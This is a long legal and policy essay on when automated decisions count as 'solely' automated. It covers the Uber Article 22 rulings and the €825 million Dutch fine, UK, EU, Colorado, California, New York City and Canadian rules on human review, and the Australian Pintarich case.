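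Because of this finding, the court also held that Uber had wrongly refused to tell the three drivers about the logic of the automated decisions, and that trade secrets did not justify refusing outright. It did not rule the same way for the fourth driver. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, says that Uber should have disclosed the factors it had used and their weights at an aggregate level.

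### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. The case began in 2020, when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

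Uber's software tracked how people drove and what customers thought of them. According to the AP's statement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), the software temporarily deactivated an account when it flagged suspected fraud or when ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP found "no human assessment here" between 2018 and 2022, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. It said that Uber had since stopped the violations.

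The software could flag a driver for suspected fraud, such as making an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, also gives Uber's defence. The company said that these suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently closed accounts for fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber has appealed.

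The fine and the earlier judgment concern different actions, as the table shows.

| Uber's action | Human involvement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Closing three drivers' accounts for alleged fraud | Two reviewers, but no proof of what they contributed | Solely automated (Court of Appeal, 2023) |
| Closing a fourth driver's account for alleged fraud | Interview beforehand | Not solely automated (Court of Appeal, 2023) |
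| Suspending drivers suspected of fraud, 2018–2022 | None, according to the AP | Solely automated (AP, 2026, under appeal) |
| Suspending drivers with low ratings and closing accounts if ratings stayed low, 2018–2022 | None, according to the AP; Uber says that people reviewed permanent closures | Solely automated (AP, 2026, under appeal) |

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the finding rests on the "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore gives little guidance on how much review is enough. It does show that the prospect of a person looking at the account later doesn't let a company treat a suspension as a minor preliminary step. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. If Uber persuades a court that employees did review permanent deactivations, the court will have to assess the quality of that review, much as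 the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, while the AP's finding covers 2018 to 2022 and includes suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. The published summary doesn't show how much of the fine is for the automation and how much is for the poor information.

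In 2026, WIE International, a foundation bringing a collective action against Uber, alleged that the company also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who is offered the ride. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already classed ride allocation and pricing as automated in April 2023, in a judgment linked to the one on closed accounts. A person could hardly review each of these decisions in the seconds available, so the outcome of a dispute about them is likely to depend on whether their effects are significant and whether an exception applies.

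### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Uber told reviewers in its protocols to look for other facts, but the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the reviewers did in practice. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives reasons to expect a gap between instructions and practice. It discusses twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a real system or an experiment. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that software will hand unusual cases to a person. A welfare system won't alert an official that income records conflict with what a claimant declared unless somebody has designed it to recognise such conflicts and report them.

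Relying on human review also assumes that the reviewer is free to disagree with the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. National rules allowed advisers to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

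In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. The EDPS says that employees were formally responsible for checking the notices but processed many without proper review, because managers had set volume targets. The employees could in theory have overridden the software, and they understood enough to do so, but the targets gave them an incentive not to.

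Supervising a system may also be a task that nobody could do well. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. An official can't recompute a model's probability from hundreds of variables. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable or bring in information the model lacked.

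Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch a system's errors. They may clarify how the system handles routine cases without revealing that it handles the case under review badly, and a simple explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using reviewers to justify buying a poor system. An agency that expects its officials to catch errors has less reason to test the software first.

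The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The regulators' guidelines already cover most of this, but not intentions, which seem impossible to prove. Robodebt suggests that regulators could look at targets instead, since a performance policy is easier to check than an employee's intentions.

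The EDPS's definition of "meaningful" differs from the legal test, and the paper states that it isn't a legal interpretation. Under the EDPS's definition, oversight is meaningful when active involvement improves the quality of decisions. The guidelines' test is whether the reviewer could change the decision and seriously considered doing so. An official who studies every file but replaces good recommendations with bad ones would meet the guidelines' test but not the EDPS's definition. A company can therefore comply with Article 22 by adding a diligent reviewer, even if that reviewer makes its decisions less accurate.

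### What can prove a real review

Under the guidelines, organisations assessing the risks of their data processing should record how much humans are involved and at what stage. In March 2025, the AP consulted on more detailed guidance. According to PPC Land, the draft required reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule a system and to use it when warranted.

Training records show whether staff have learned what an output means and when it tends to be wrong. Reporting lines show whether a reviewer needs permission to depart from the output, and whether the manager who gives permission must also meet a speed target. Records of what appeared on the reviewer's screen show whether she had any information apart from the output. Letters, calls and interviews show whether she sought more, and the Court of Appeal relied heavily on their absence.

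The average time spent per case can rule out a proper review. An official who handles 200 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file takes ten minutes, she can't have read them all, even if the protocol requires it. A longer average doesn't prove that she did, since she might spend an hour on a few files and seconds on the rest, so a regulator would need the time for each case.

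Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose the official reviews 1,000 recommendations and overrides none. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful official would notice half of the errors, she should have overridden about 25. If errors are independent, the chance of a careful official overriding none is 0.975^1,000, or about one in 100 billion, so we can safely conclude that she wasn't reviewing carefully.

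If the software is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the same official would override an average of one recommendation in every 2,000 cases. The chance that she overrides none in 1,000 cases is then about 61%, so her record is consistent with careful work. A regulator who doesn't know the software's error rate can't tell these situations apart. A high override rate doesn't prove that a review is good either, because the official may be rejecting correct recommendations or departing from the software more often for people she likes.

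An agency could get better evidence by adding old files with known outcomes to the queue and attaching deliberately wrong recommendations to some of them. If officials correct 40 of 50 wrong recommendations, the agency has direct evidence that they can and do disagree with the recommendations, but if they correct only two, their authority to disagree makes little practical difference. DWP already mixes control-group requests with those its model refers, so something similar is feasible in a working benefits system. The agency would have to keep the test files from affecting real claimants, and officials might behave differently if they knew about the tests.

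### The UK's rule since the 2025 Act

The UK has kept the distinction between decisions with and without meaningful human involvement but has changed its legal consequences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In the EU, the standard of meaningful human involvement appears only in guidelines and case law.

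An organisation that takes such decisions no longer needs to fit them into one of the three exceptions. It can, for example, rely on its legitimate interests, a flexible ground that EU law doesn't accept for these decisions. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. For the rest, the safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

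Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that Uber's process might still have been unlawful under these rules, and recommends that companies keep a person available for anyone who believes automation has produced an unfair result. The AP found that Uber had not informed its drivers properly, and drivers who don't know that software suspended them can't easily ask for a person.

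The UK's approach mostly replaces human review before a decision with review afterwards, on request. Suppose software decides to suspend 1,000 drivers, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers notice 80% of the errors they see. If they review every suspension before it takes effect, they prevent 32 of the 40 errors. If they review only on request and 30% of the wrongly suspended drivers ask, they correct about ten, after those drivers have already lost income. However, reviewers would have far fewer cases if they reviewed only on request, so they could spend longer on each and might notice more errors.

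The proportion of people who ask for human intervention depends on whether they know they can. Research that the AP published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right. The UK's law and population are different, but its safeguards also depend on people knowing their rights.

The Act doesn't specify what makes human involvement meaningful. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count, and the ICO issued draft guidance on the new rules in 2026. The distinction still matters in the UK because an organisation doesn't have to provide the Article 22C safeguards if its reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

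### The Commission's attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction on 19 November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have turned Article 22 from a right "not to be subject" to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The conditions were much the same as the three existing exceptions.

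The main change concerned decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. If a bank employee could assess a loan application, it is hard for the bank to argue that automating the decision is necessary. Under the Commission's text, an employee's ability to make the decision would not have stopped the bank from fully automating it. Companies would have found it much easier to use the contract exception openly, without adding an employee to the process.

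PPC Land suggests that Uber's case would have looked different under this text. That is probably right for the finding on automation, if Uber could have shown that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers. But Uber would still have had to inform drivers and let them contest the outcome before a human.

The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council removed the rewrite of Article 22 from its drafts in 2026. PPC Land still described the provision as "in flux" that August, and in November Mills & Reeve described the old rule, with its three exceptions, as the law in force. The case law on nominal reviewers therefore still applies to companies in the EU.

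### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Article 22 imposes strict duties on an organisation that makes decisions without meaningful human involvement, but the duties no longer apply once there is just enough involvement to count as meaningful. An organisation near that threshold therefore gains a lot by adding a reviewer, especially an inexpensive one.

If a company's software flags 100,000 accounts a year, employees need about 833 hours to spend 30 seconds on each, or 25,000 hours to spend 15 minutes on each. At €40 an hour, the longer, proper review costs about €970,000 more a year. A company that cared only about money would choose the 30-second review unless the expected penalty exceeded that amount. The yearly chance of getting caught would have to be about 10% if the fine were €10 million, or about 0.12% if it were €825 million.

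Brief human review may leave the people affected with fewer rights than full automation would. A company that openly relies on the contract exception must explain the logic of its system and offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. If a court accepts that the company's brief review was meaningful, those duties no longer apply. The fourth Uber driver got an interview, unlike the others, but failed to obtain the information they won.

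Supporters of the test can reply that courts and regulators look at evidence, not job titles. In the Uber case, the company had named reviewers, a two-person rule and written protocols, but it still lost against three drivers because it could not show what the reviewers had contributed. The court did not expect the drivers to prove what the reviewers had done. If courts consistently put that burden on the company, a nominal reviewer is a poor defence, because there will be no evidence that she influenced the decision. Under SCHUFA, a supplier whose score plays a determining role also can't rely on the involvement of an employee at the bank that buys the score.

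But somebody first has to bring a case, and this is the weaker part of the reply. A union backed the four drivers, and the AP's fine came six years after the French complaint, for conduct that ended in 2022. According to figures from the European Data Protection Board, the regulators' joint body, cited by PPC Land, Dutch regulators imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023. Many of those cases would have been minor or unfounded, so the figure doesn't measure a serious violator's chance of being caught, but it doesn't suggest that fines are common. EU countries can also exempt their public authorities from fines, so some of the agencies that make the most consequential decisions may not have to consider the risk of one.

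Enforcement may also lead companies to make human involvement look more substantial than it is. After the 2023 judgment, a company's lawyers might well advise it to telephone every driver before closing an account. Some of those calls would save drivers from wrongful dismissal, but others would be scripted conversations with an employee who can't change the decision. It is harder to fake a review of test files that contain deliberately wrong recommendations, because the reviewer has to find the errors.

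The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is automated and treat it as if it operated alone. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The presumption is advice on designing oversight, not a rule of law. If legislators adopted it, a police force in Durham's position would owe suspects the Article 22 safeguards until it could show, from its own records, that officers were reaching their own conclusions.

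## Laws that regulate influence on a decision

A company in the EU can take a decision outside Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, if a court accepts that the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Some legislators have instead written laws that apply based on how much a system's output influences a person's decision. Under such a law, a company that adds a reviewer keeps its duties as long as the output still affects the reviewer's choice, but someone has to determine how much the output influenced the decision.

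Most of these laws cover hiring, so one hiring process can show how they differ. Suppose 400 people apply for a job at a private company. A model ranks them. A recruiter reads the 40 highest-ranked applications, leaving the other 360 unread by anyone, and interviews eight people.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination that never took effect. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A company has duties when it uses such technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan, insurance or public benefits. To count, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and must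 affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending.

The Act excludes ordinary software such as calculators and spell-checkers, and tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention. A 12% fraud score on a benefit claim might therefore fall outside the Act, even though the Act covers public benefits.

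The company must give notice before it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

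European regulators describe human involvement in similar terms, but in Colorado the company must provide the review to a person it has already turned down. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner stresses in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the Act has no general exception for human-reviewed decisions.

The Act's reach depends on the meaning of "de minimis". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two definitions in August. Under the stricter one, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it is de minimis if it isn't a substantial factor, and a company could show this by pointing to other factors that played a much larger role. If a manager weights a model's score at 20% and her own interview at 80%, the score isn't de minimis under the stricter definition but might be under the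 looser one.

Under both versions, an output was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, if the decision-maker saw it or it screened what she saw, and if the outcome matched it. The versions differed in how a company could rebut this presumption. Under the stricter standard, the company could show that the decision-maker recorded her own judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or went against it. The looser standard would have come close to restoring the exemption for human review, because the company could instead show that she had authority and expertise and had reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome.

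An example in the interim draft of 6 October points towards the stricter standard. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft presumes that a tool for scoring candidates for promotion influences the decision even if the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files. The employer could still try to rebut the presumption.

The department adopted its rules in November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may be delayed. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Under a court order that both xAI and Colorado's attorney general requested, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, though it may decide not to. If it does, the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides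 the request, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, so a rejected applicant can't sue over them in the meantime.

### California's two tests

The California Privacy Protection Agency drafted an influence test and then abandoned it. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that "substantially" facilitates human decision-making, meaning that a person uses its output as a "key factor", for example when a reviewer treats a score as a primary factor. The final regulations, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, cover only technology that a business uses to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*.

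California's regulations define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, which is much closer to the EU's "solely" than to Colorado's test. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, the human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A company with such a reviewer avoids the duties that come with automated decisions, including letting people see how the company used the technology and, in some cases, opt out. Those duties also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" and adds that many systems fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain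 businesses.

Colorado's stricter standard also gives an employer a reason to hide the ranking from the recruiter, while California's test gives it a reason to make sure she understands and considers the ranking. An employer in both states could have her record her own assessment first, then look at the ranking before she decides. That would probably satisfy California's test and would give the employer some evidence in Colorado, at least where she kept to her original assessment.

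A separate California law, SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027 to discipline and termination but not to hiring. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system. An employer that "primarily relies" on an output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee that it relied on the output and that someone corroborated it. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. An employer that relies less on an output doesn't have to have the decision corroborated or notify the employee.

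The act doesn't define "primarily", which could have made it very hard for a dismissed worker to win, so the legislature shifted the burden of proof. Once it is clear that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

The duty to corroborate is weak because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded two idle hours a day. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find those idle hours even if the scanner was faulty. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That might have led the manager to ask the worker or test the scanner, which the final text allows but doesn't require. The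 civil penalty is $500 per violation.

### New York City's test of relative weight

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer to commission an independent bias audit of a hiring tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies when the employer uses a score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's rules limit this to employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

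An example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how New York's law differs from Colorado's. An employer gives a model's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. In Colorado, the employer must explain the score's role to an unsuccessful candidate. In New York, the employer wouldn't need an audit, because the model's score doesn't outweigh the interviewers' scores.

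Employers in New York decide for themselves whether their tools meet this description. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer might have no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters had enough discretion to put the tool outside the definition. An applicant can't tell from the website which of these is true.

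In December 2025, the state comptroller's office found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed the same companies and identified one. The comptroller's cases are only potential because its auditors faced the same difficulty in establishing how each employer used its tool. An influence test is very hard to enforce when it lets employers classify themselves and doesn't require them to record their reasons.

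### Canada's directive and the EU AI Act

Canada's federal government uses a wider definition for its own departments. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A department that showed an official a 12% fraud score would be using such a system even if the official studied every file. The department doesn't have to show how much the score mattered. It completes an impact assessment that puts the system into one of four levels, which determines the department's duties. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive doesn't bind private employers, so it wouldn't apply to the company with 400 applicants.

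The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a human assessment, or improving work that a person has already completed. The exemption will often not apply in hiring, because it excludes any system that profiles people. A model that ranks applicants by their likely performance is profiling them, because it evaluates each one from their personal data.

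Human oversight doesn't exempt a high-risk system either. Under Article 14, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires someone to read every application. An employer could try to comply by having a trained recruiter check a sample of the 360 rejected applications and letting her open any of the others. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

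### Who is covered among the 400 applicants

The table shows how each law would apply to the ranking of 400 people, assuming the law is in force and covers the employer. The table also includes Article 22 for comparison.

| Law | The 360 whom nobody read | The 40 whom the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the cut at 40 counts as a decision | No, if her review was meaningful |
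| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Under the drafts, presumed if she saw the ranks and her choice matched them |
| California privacy regulations | Yes, if the cut counts as a decision | No, if she meets the test for a reviewer |
| California SB 947 | No, as it doesn't cover hiring | No, as it doesn't cover hiring |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, because the rank alone determined who advanced | Only if the rank outweighed every other criterion or overruled her view |
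| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes |

Every law that covers hiring can apply to the 360 applicants, but under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations the employer could still argue that there was only one decision, about whom to hire, and that the recruiter was fully involved in it. A court would then have to decide whether the cut at 40 was a separate decision. Colorado's Act avoids most of this argument because it lists "constraining" as a form of influence, and the drafts add outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. Neither provision requires a court to identify the step at which the 360 lost their chance.

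The tests give more varied results for the 40. If the recruiter saw the ranks and interviewed the top eight, the other 32 can rely on Colorado's presumption. If she interviewed the person ranked 35th and rejected the person ranked third, the employer can tell the rejected applicant that she went against the model. The employer could also remove the ranks before passing on the 40 applications, which would make the presumption hard to apply to her choice among them. Removing the ranks is easy and also removes most of the model's influence on this choice, so it is a good result for a law of this kind, although it does not help the other 360 applicants.

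Some duties apply before anyone knows which group each applicant will be in. Colorado and New York require the employer to give notice before it uses the ranking, so all 400 applicants should receive the notice.

### Proving influence

The presumption in Colorado's drafts depends partly on agreement between the output and the outcome, which is weak evidence of influence. Suppose the recruiter rejects 32 of the 40 people without looking at the ranks. Since 80% of the applicants are outside the model's top eight, about 26 of her 32 rejections would match the model's even if her choices and the ranking were unrelated. The real number would probably be higher, because two competent assessments of the same applications should agree more often than chance.

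In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the presumption and asked the department to narrow it. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the public hearing in October disagreed about cases in which an output and an independent human review produce the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on whether the person had relied on the output, while others supported the presumption.

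The objection is right about the statistics, but that doesn't mean the applicant should have to prove influence. She would need to show what the recruiter would have done without the ranking, and she can't see the recruiter's notes or screen. The employer can easily create this evidence by having the recruiter record a view before seeing the ranking. A presumption of influence that is sometimes wrong seems fairer than a requirement that applicants could almost never meet. It is also more tolerable because it usually leads to a notice and possibly a second look, not a ban on the tool.

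An employer could measure how much its model influences recruiters by hiding the ranks in a random half of cases. If recruiters interview 30% of highly ranked applicants when they see the rank and 20% when they don't, seeing the rank accounts for about a third of the interviews among highly ranked applicants whose rank was shown. This measures the effect on the group, but it can't identify which applicants were interviewed because of the rank. It also can't detect the influence of the earlier cut, since recruiters never see the applicants below it.

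Influence tests may also cover too much. Under Colorado's Act, if a recruiter asks a chatbot to compare two candidates and glances at the answer, the employer may owe the rejected candidate a written explanation. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's. CCIA wants a presumption that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the Act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even when that person refers to the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* objects more broadly that the Act could cover much ordinary business activity.

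CCIA's proposal would bring back the problem the Act was meant to avoid, because an employee can have full authority on paper and never use it. The complaint about breadth is stronger. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that an output will usually be more than a trivial factor, since otherwise the company would have no reason to use the tool. If that is right, the test of influence is close to a test of whether the company used a tool that evaluates people. Canada's directive reaches a similar result explicitly, without requiring anyone to measure influence.

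Whether that is too broad depends on how heavy the duties are. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the 2024 act would have required impact assessments, risk management policies and disclosures to the attorney general, whereas the new Act relies mainly on notices. For the company with 400 applicants, the largest variable cost is probably human review. If 5% of the 360 unread applicants ask for it and each review takes 15 minutes, the recruiter spends four and a half hours on 18 applications. Reading all 360 at the same pace would take her 90 hours. A duty this light can reasonably apply to most decision support. A prohibition like Article 22's would be much more disruptive with the same trigger.

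The low cost also limits what applicants gain. Few may ask for a review, and if someone asks three weeks after a rejection, the company may already have filled the job. The October draft would help some applicants by requiring the employer, where possible, to pause an adverse outcome while it corrects wrong data. An employer may also refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable". According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the adopted rules specify when companies can decline a review.

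### When a software agent carries out the steps

In the hiring example, the model produces a ranking and a person acts on it. A software agent can take several steps in a row without waiting for a person. An agent told to fill a vacancy might collect applications, email people about missing documents, summarise each application, rank the summaries, book interviews and send rejections. When it sends a rejection, it carries out a decision as well as producing an output. If nobody reviewed that rejection, even a law limited to "solely" automated decisions should cover it.

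The earlier steps are harder to classify. Colorado's Act treats summarising, administrative routing and routine scheduling as harmless unless they materially influence a consequential decision. If an agent takes five such steps, and each loses or garbles 3% of the good applications that reach it, about 14% will be lost or garbled by the end. A regulator who examined the steps one at a time might still find each one trivial. The Act refers to "an ADMT output" in the singular and leaves open whether several small influences should be added together.

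Two details of the Colorado scheme would still bring many agents within it. The exclusion for summarising and routing covers only tools used "solely" for those tasks, so it doesn't apply to an agent that also ranks applicants. The August proposals also define an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A summary stating that an applicant managed four people for two years would probably remain outside the Act, but describing her leadership experience as limited would be an inference.

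Definitions that depend on a visible score may work less well. Both Local Law 144 and SB 947 refer to a system that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. An agent that goes straight from reading applications to booking interviews has in effect classified the applicants, but its operator may never see a classification. An employer could then argue that the system issued no simplified output. A court ought to reject that argument, because otherwise a company could escape these laws by automating more of the process.

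Employers may respond by having a recruiter approve the agent's final interview list. For her approval to count as human involvement in California, she would need to consider relevant information beyond the list. If the agent discarded an application at the second step because it misread an attachment, the list would not show the error. She would need a record of what the agent received and did at each step, and enough time to review it.

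That record may be spread across several companies, because an agent can combine one company's language model with another's recruitment software, and a staffing firm may run the combined system. Under Colorado's October draft, an employer that hires from a staffing firm's automated shortlist remains responsible for complying with the Act. The August draft would require a company that builds another developer's system into its own product to obtain the original documentation and pass it on. That documentation describes how a component works in general, but to explain a particular rejection within 30 days, the employer also needs to know which component screened out the applicant. Its contract with the staffing firm would therefore have to give it access to the system's logs.

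## Whether a public authority has decided when a computer did the work

When a company's software rejects an applicant, the company has rejected her. A public authority's position is less simple because legislation gives its powers to particular people. If none of them reached a conclusion, the authority may not have made a decision.

Whether there is a decision affects what a claimant can challenge and whether the authority can change its mind. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but not usually against an official's provisional view. Courts reviewing government action generally look for something final, or at least something that settles an issue in practice. A decision also binds the authority. Officials who have validly granted a payment can't normally withdraw it because they regret it, so the claimant can rely on the decision letter when signing a lease.

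### The letter nobody read

In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told Joseph Pintarich that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an ATO officer. Pintarich told Celantano by phone that he would have to borrow, and asked for the arrangement in writing to take to his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay the tax itself, about A$822,000, while the ATO considered the interest.

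Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. According to Accountants Daily, he couldn't change the text or the interest calculation. The resulting letter, in the Deputy Commissioner's name, gave A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano didn't read it before it went out. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid the full sum on the due date. In May 2015, the ATO refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest.

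Pintarich argued that the ATO had used its power to waive the interest in 2014 and couldn't use it again. He lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges agreed with him that the letter offered to clear the whole debt for A$839,115.43. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The ATO had sent the letter, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed that he couldn't waive more than A$75,000.

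Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Celantano had the authority and was handling the request, and nothing warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without noticing the typist's error. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since agencies already used software for bulk decisions.

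The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on official letters, but expected such cases to be rare. It added that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect a conclusion. This protection is limited because the evidence is mostly the official's own account of his thinking, which the recipient can rarely contradict.

Under Kerr's approach, a faulty template that waived A$30,000 for each of 10,000 taxpayers could cost the public A$300 million, unless the authority showed that the apparent decisions were legally invalid. It could argue, for instance, that the officer never considered the conditions for a waiver. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue invalidity. Kerr's approach still seems better to me, because it makes the authority identify a legal error instead of letting it deny that it decided at all.

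The court also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter was a contract, or that the ATO couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on, because he hadn't raised either point at trial. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). Pintarich therefore still owed whatever interest the ATO had not waived, as well as the bank loan. A senior ATO officer called the outcome "a bad look", and the academic article *‘It is a bad look’* takes its title from that remark.

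### Statutes that supply the missing decision-maker

The majority said its test was a general statement that might not suit every issue. If courts applied it to a system with no officer, a computer's refusal of a benefit would not be a decision, and the claimant might have nothing to appeal against.

Legislators can prevent this by passing a law that treats a computer's result as an official's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating it.

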